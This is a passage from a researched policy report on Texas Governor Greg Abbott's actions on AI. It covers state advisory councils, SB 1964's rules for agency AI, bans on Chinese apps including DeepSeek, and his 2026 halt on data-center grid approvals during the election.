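The council had seven members, four of them appointed by the governor. The statute, as published by FindLaw, reserved those four seats for specialists, including one academic in ethics, one in AI and an expert on police use of the technology. Abbott filled them in February 2024, eight months after signing the law. *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2024) lists his appointees as former US attorney John Bash, Mark Stone, Dean Teffer and Angela Wilkins. The head of DIR or a deputy took another seat. The last two went to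 the co-chairs, Representative Giovanni Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Agencies had until 1 July 2024 to list their automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports government decisions. According to Texas 2036, a policy group, they also had to report whether an independent party had tested each system and whether anyone had tested it for bias. The council then had to review how these systems affected residents' legal rights, consider whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI, and send the legislature its recommendations by 1 December 2024. The council ended on 1 January 2025, nine days after Capriglione filed HB 1709.

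### Rules for the state's own AI

GovTech reported that Abbott signed four other AI bills along with TRAIGA on 22 June 2025, but legislative trackers date them to 20 June. One is SB 441, and the other three concern government.

HB 2818 created an AI division in the Department of Information Resources (DIR) to help agencies use generative AI, mainly to replace outdated computer systems. Replacing these systems sometimes costs more than an agency has budgeted, partly because it takes so many people, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. HB 3512 added AI to the yearly cybersecurity training for government employees. It applies to those who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties, Industry Insider reported.

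SB 1964 is the most important of the three because it applies many of the rules legislators had dropped for private companies to state agencies. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* defines a "heightened scrutiny" system as one specifically intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision about someone's access to a government service. A factor is controlling if it could change the outcome. HB 1709's test for high-risk systems was narrower because a system's output had to outweigh every other factor.

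If an agency uses software to score applications for unemployment benefits, and the score can determine who gets them, the agency or its vendor must assess the risk that the system will unlawfully harm members of a protected group. Applicants cannot read the assessment because SB 1964 makes it confidential. DIR must also set minimum standards for such systems, including tests of security and performance before an agency starts using one. A bank that scores loan applications with similar software has no such duties under TRAIGA.

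Enforcement is more lenient than under TRAIGA. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation but cannot seek fines. A vendor gets two successive 30-day periods to fix a problem before an agency can cancel its contract, and the state comptroller can bar a vendor that has lost more than one contract this way.

The two laws also conflict on disclosure. Under SB 1964, a state agency doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with AI if a reasonable person would know. TRAIGA requires the notice even then, so an agency has to follow TRAIGA to comply with both.

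SB 1964 lets Abbott or his designee fill all eight seats on the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board, more than he appoints to either council. The board helps agencies adopt AI and recommends rules to repeal. In November 2025, Abbott chose six state officials and two private-sector executives, according to StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* (2025).

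### Abbott's comments on these laws

Abbott made his fullest comment when he signed HB 2060. "We must ensure that this technology is developed in a responsible and ethical way", he said in *Governor Abbott Establishes New Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2023), adding that this would help the state's economy grow. HB 2060 did little to ensure responsible development, since it dealt with the systems agencies used and put no duties on private developers.

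Abbott made his clearest statement on deepfakes when he vetoed HB 449 on 22 June 2025. The bill, which covered sexual deepfakes, had passed the House 147 to 0 and the Senate 31 to 0. In his veto proclamation (Texas Secretary of State, 2025), he called the spread of such material "alarming". He said the bill's author had asked for the veto because SB 441 and other new laws were more comprehensive. The veto therefore does not show that he opposed restrictions on deepfakes.

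From 2019 to 2025, Abbott consistently approved bans on specific harmful uses of AI and measures to expand and supervise its use in government. His signatures are weak evidence of how much he cared about these issues, because legislators wrote the bills and most passed almost unanimously. SB 441 is a partial exception, since 33 House members voted against the final version, but Abbott did not treat it as a priority. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs Over 300 Critical Bills Passed During 89th Regular Legislative* (2025) highlighted 15 of the 306 bills he signed on 20 June 2025. These included bills on daylight saving time and free college applications, but none on AI.

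## Abbott's own orders and statements: Chinese apps and data centers

On 31 January 2025, almost five months before he signed TRAIGA, Abbott banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state government devices. Americans had started using it in large numbers only a few weeks earlier. Texas was the first state to restrict DeepSeek in this way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Texas governor orders ban on DeepSeek, RedNote for government devices* (2025).

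### The ban on Chinese apps

Abbott told two agencies to add six apps to the state's list of prohibited technologies, the software and equipment that Texas bars from government devices on security grounds. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) lists one AI app, DeepSeek; two social media apps, RedNote and Lemon8; and three share-trading apps, Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. State employees and contractors may not use any of them on state-owned devices or on personal devices they use for work.

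Abbott's DeepSeek ban applied an existing policy to a new product. He cited espionage, saying Texas would not let the Chinese Communist Party infiltrate its critical infrastructure "through data-harvesting AI and social media apps". He had used much the same reasoning in December 2022, when he ordered agencies to ban TikTok from their devices. In 2023 a statewide security plan followed, as did SB 1893, which put the ban on TikTok and similar apps into law. In November 2024 he issued executive order GA-48, which told agencies and public universities to protect sensitive information better, according to the University of Houston's *Prohibited Technologies*.

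The legal basis for the bans differs by app. Texas A&M University System's *Updated Prohibited Tech Guidance* (2025) classifies RedNote and Lemon8, but not DeepSeek, as social media apps covered by the statute, which allows few exceptions. The DeepSeek ban therefore seems to rest on Abbott's directive alone, so a later governor could probably lift it without the legislature.

The list grew much longer in 2026. In a letter of 20 January, Abbott (2026) put the Texas Cyber Command, a new state cybersecurity agency, in charge of finding technologies to add. Six days later he announced 26 additions (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026). They include the AI developers Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax; the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii; the battery maker CATL; the router maker TP-Link; and the clothing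 retailer Shein.

### What the ban protects against

Products are listed because of who controls their makers, with little regard for what the products do, so the list includes both a chatbot and a clothing retailer. TxDOT's *Prohibited Technologies List*, the state transportation department's version, bans all products from the developers and manufacturers it names and from their subsidiaries and affiliates.

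This is a sensible test if the worry is that a Chinese company will pass data to its government. Suppose a state employee pastes a family's benefits file into DeepSeek's app. The file goes to a company that Chinese law can compel to cooperate with the state, regardless of how good the chatbot's answer is.

The test fits less well when an agency runs a Chinese model on its own computers. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download, and one running on a closed network sends nothing to China. It could still have hidden flaws, but Abbott's stated reason, data harvesting, would not apply. In February 2025 the Texas A&M University System noted that DIR had not said whether the ban covered the downloadable model. A ban on all of a developer's products would cover it if read literally.

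The list doesn't apply to private citizens or businesses. An employee who pastes the same benefits file into an American chatbot doesn't violate it, though other privacy rules may apply. The list also doesn't address whether a system gives false answers or treats applicants unfairly. TRAIGA and SB 1964 partly address those risks for government.

Abbott's comments on the 2026 additions are among his most direct on the dangers of AI. He said that "hostile adversaries harvest user data through AI and other applications and hardware" to exploit and manipulate people. The danger he described comes from foreign owners. His orders on Chinese technology do not address chatbots' effects on children, job losses, or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems.

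### Recruiting data centers

Abbott was much friendlier to the American AI industry, particularly when it wanted to build in Texas. TRAIGA does not regulate data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Texas has offered large data centers a sales tax exemption since 2013, before Abbott became governor. Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026) described the state's tax incentives as among the most generous in the country.

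The best-known result is in Abilene, the flagship site of OpenAI's Stargate project. Environmental regulators helped speed up such projects. A large new source of air pollution normally needs a major permit, which requires an extensive review and gives neighbors a chance to object. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reported that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) let Stargate and some other data centers avoid that process by first getting minor permits. Abbott appoints TCEQ's commissioners, but his own statements are better evidence of what he wanted.

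When Google announced a $40 billion investment in Texas in November 2025, Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development". His staff continued to recruit technology firms, meeting with them on 16 December.

By then he had also signed SB 6, a June 2025 law on very large users of electricity, mainly those that want at least 75 megawatts. Developers often ask to connect the same project in several places and build only one, so SB 6 makes them disclose similar requests and pay toward the study of each. It also lets the grid operator cut off newly connected large users before homes in an emergency, and it requires a study and state approval before a data center can draw power directly from an existing power plant (Compute Law Blog, 2026). SB 6 shows that Texas was worried about data centers and the grid a year before Abbott turned against the industry, though legislators wrote the bill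 and he kept recruiting data centers after signing it.

### The June letter

In a letter of 10 June 2026, Abbott (2026) gave new instructions to the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), which regulates electricity, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main power grid. He appoints the PUC's commissioners, and the PUC oversees ERCOT. He told the PUC to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need, and to ensure that connecting them *reduces* household bills.

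The second demand makes some sense, because a new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the cost of the existing network. Suppose ten customers share a network that costs $100 a year, so each pays $10. If an eleventh customer of the same size joins, each pays $9.09. But if the new customer needs a line that costs another $20 a year and everyone shares that cost, each pays $10.91. Data centers can lower other people's bills only if they pay for what is built to serve them.

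Abbott also promised to work with legislators in 2027 on a longer list of measures. New data centers would have to use water-efficient cooling, add to the state's generating capacity and reduce their effects on neighbors through setbacks and quieter equipment. Large ones would report their electricity and water use every year. He also wanted to repeal their sales tax exemptions, which he grouped with "other outdated or unnecessary incentives". That summer he called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods.

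Webb (2026) noted in *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown* that the "epicenter" remark had come only months earlier. Still, Abbott seemed satisfied with the regulators' work for a few weeks. On 24 July he published their response, and *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) said they were "already taking concrete steps".

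### The halt of 3 August

Ten days later, Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to stop approving data centers until they had audited every one in the process of connecting to the grid. In his letter, Abbott (2026) wrote that ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and that data centers accounted for about 90 percent of that. He also said some data centers had failed to complete a PUC survey of their water and power use. ERCOT complied the same day. Its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) told utilities that ERCOT would miss a deadline later that week for notifying them how it had classified their projects.

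The order at first seemed to require an audit of nearly 2,000 proposed data centers (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). At a PUC meeting on 14 August, officials narrowed the audit to the 250 to 300 projects in Batch Zero, ERCOT's first attempt to study large requests together instead of one at a time (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). Those projects alone have requested about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the grid's record demand.

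A presentation that ERCOT (2026) gave the PUC on 20 August explains which projects had to wait.

| Project | Effect of the halt |
|---|---|
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine of 75 megawatts or more, not yet running | Cannot start drawing power until ERCOT finishes the verification |
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine of 25 to 75 megawatts, not yet running | Can still connect, but must answer questions about its effect on the community |
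| Factory or other large user | Can still get approval to start, but must pass verification if it is in Batch Zero |
| Data center already running | None |

The immediate effect was small. Only 17 projects had passed every other test and were waiting for ERCOT's permission to start in 2026. Their projected demand after five years is about 6.6 gigawatts, or 1.4 percent of the requests Abbott cited. The 157 medium-sized projects that ERCOT had counted in April, which total nearly 8.8 gigawatts, could continue connecting. The order also didn't stop anyone from constructing a building, though a developer could finish one and have no electricity for it. *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, told clients that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development."

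### What the audit asks

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether each Batch Zero project is real and meets the entry requirements. Depending on the type of project, the developer may need control of the land, money put up as security, orders for equipment that takes a long time to deliver, binding construction contracts and a confirmed customer. Under the original rules, developers could meet many of these requirements with a signed declaration. ERCOT can now ask for the purchase orders and contracts themselves, and it planned to inspect some of the sites due to start before April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but ERCOT will remove a project from Batch Zero if it fails the check or its developer doesn't respond.

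The second part surveys effects on the community and includes the medium-sized projects. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) gave the combined total. Developers must report their tax breaks, expected electricity and water use, cooling systems, owners, and any steps to limit noise, light and traffic.

The survey sets no limits on any of these things. A company only has to report its figures, and Abbott's letter gives no grounds for rejecting one that reports heavy water use or a large tax break. He wanted the answers partly to prepare for the 2027 legislative session, and any limits would have to come from that session.

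ERCOT planned to file reports on both parts by 10 December 2026, a week before a PUC meeting. The delay also affected its Batch Zero study. On 14 August, ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, said it still hoped to finish the study by April 2027. Six days later, Utility Dive (2026) quoted him as saying, "We will not have the study done by April 9, 2027".

It is unclear whether ERCOT finished the audit early. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) stated on 19 November that the audit was complete, but under ERCOT's published schedule it was still open in early December. ERCOT may have finished collecting answers by 19 November without having filed its reports.

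### The companies' response and the quarrel with Trump

The industry mostly went along with Abbott, and within two weeks at least 43 companies had publicly supported his approach. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) named Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara among those committing to his standards, which broadly required companies to protect the grid, save water, respect neighborhoods and pay their own way. Abbott publicized the pledges in his press releases. The companies risked little by making them, because ERCOT's audit plan included no test of whether anyone kept them. Serious developers also stood to benefit if the audit removed speculative projects ahead of them in the queue.

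President Trump, whose administration wants data centers built quickly, criticized Abbott for turning against them. Abbott did not soften his tone toward the industry. On 23 August, Axios reported that he had said data center companies had "dug their own grave". With that remark, he blamed the companies for the public backlash and left out the state's part in it. Texas had helped them build with tax breaks and quick permits, and Abbott had encouraged them.

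### The grid or the election

Abbott presented the halt as a way to keep the grid stable. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called it a "striking reversal" by a governor up for reelection in November. There is evidence for both grid stability and reelection as motives.

The grid problem was real, although the figure of 474 gigawatts exaggerates it, because ERCOT and the industry agree that many of the projects will never be built. The inflated figure also makes planning harder, because ERCOT cannot plan power lines or forecast demand without knowing which projects are serious. The data it received was often poor. It had reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers must submit, and only about 18 percent were acceptable the first time. It makes sense to weed out doubtful projects before studying the rest.

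ERCOT officials told the PUC that they had already planned spot checks of the Batch Zero projects, and that Abbott's letter moved the checks to the front of the process and added some requirements. By August, requests had been building up for several years and had overwhelmed the old system, and ERCOT had been working on Batch Zero since the start of 2026. Abbott had called Texas the center of AI development while those requests were piling up.

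By the summer, public opinion had changed. Cobler reported growing anger at the pace of construction, and Abbott's letter cited recent hearings and public meetings. Much of what he asked developers, such as how they would control noise and how far from neighbors they would build, related to residents' complaints rather than to grid stability.

Abbott's letter set no deadline for the audit, and ERCOT proposed the December date. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that ERCOT would approve no large data centers until after the election. That would have suited a candidate who didn't want new ones opening during the campaign, but the timetable is weaker evidence of that motive than it would be if Abbott had set it himself.

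Abbott separately told TCEQ to stop approving environmental permits for data center projects. The advocacy groups FracTracker and Public Citizen counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*), but TCEQ said it was complying (Foxhall 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). By 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost the election and more than three weeks before ERCOT's reports were due, TCEQ had resumed its reviews (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). If the purpose of the pause had been to learn how data centers would affect the state's water and neighborhoods before approving more of them, it would have made sense to wait for the reports.

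The election therefore explains the timing and publicity of the halt better than the grid does. The policy could still have been sincere, since voters were worried about their bills and their water, and responding to such worries is part of a governor's job. Abbott had also promised to repeal the industry's tax exemption, and repeal would have cost the industry far more than a few months' delay. But he could not have done so before the election, so it is hard to know how firmly he meant the promise.

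Neither the June letter nor the August one mentions artificial intelligence. Abbott treated data centers as large users of electricity and water, and everything he asked about them would apply equally to a cryptocurrency mine. His turn against data centers is therefore poor evidence that he had become more worried about AI itself.

### Hinojosa's moratorium

Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa despite the halt, though the result alone cannot show how much data centers mattered to voters. Hinojosa has pledged to impose a moratorium when she takes office in January, according to Focal News. She will also face the questions Abbott left for the 2027 legislature, including whether data centers should keep their sales tax exemption. Abbott's appointees on the PUC are scheduled to meet on 17 December, a week after ERCOT's reports are due, and could let some of the waiting projects connect before she takes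 office.
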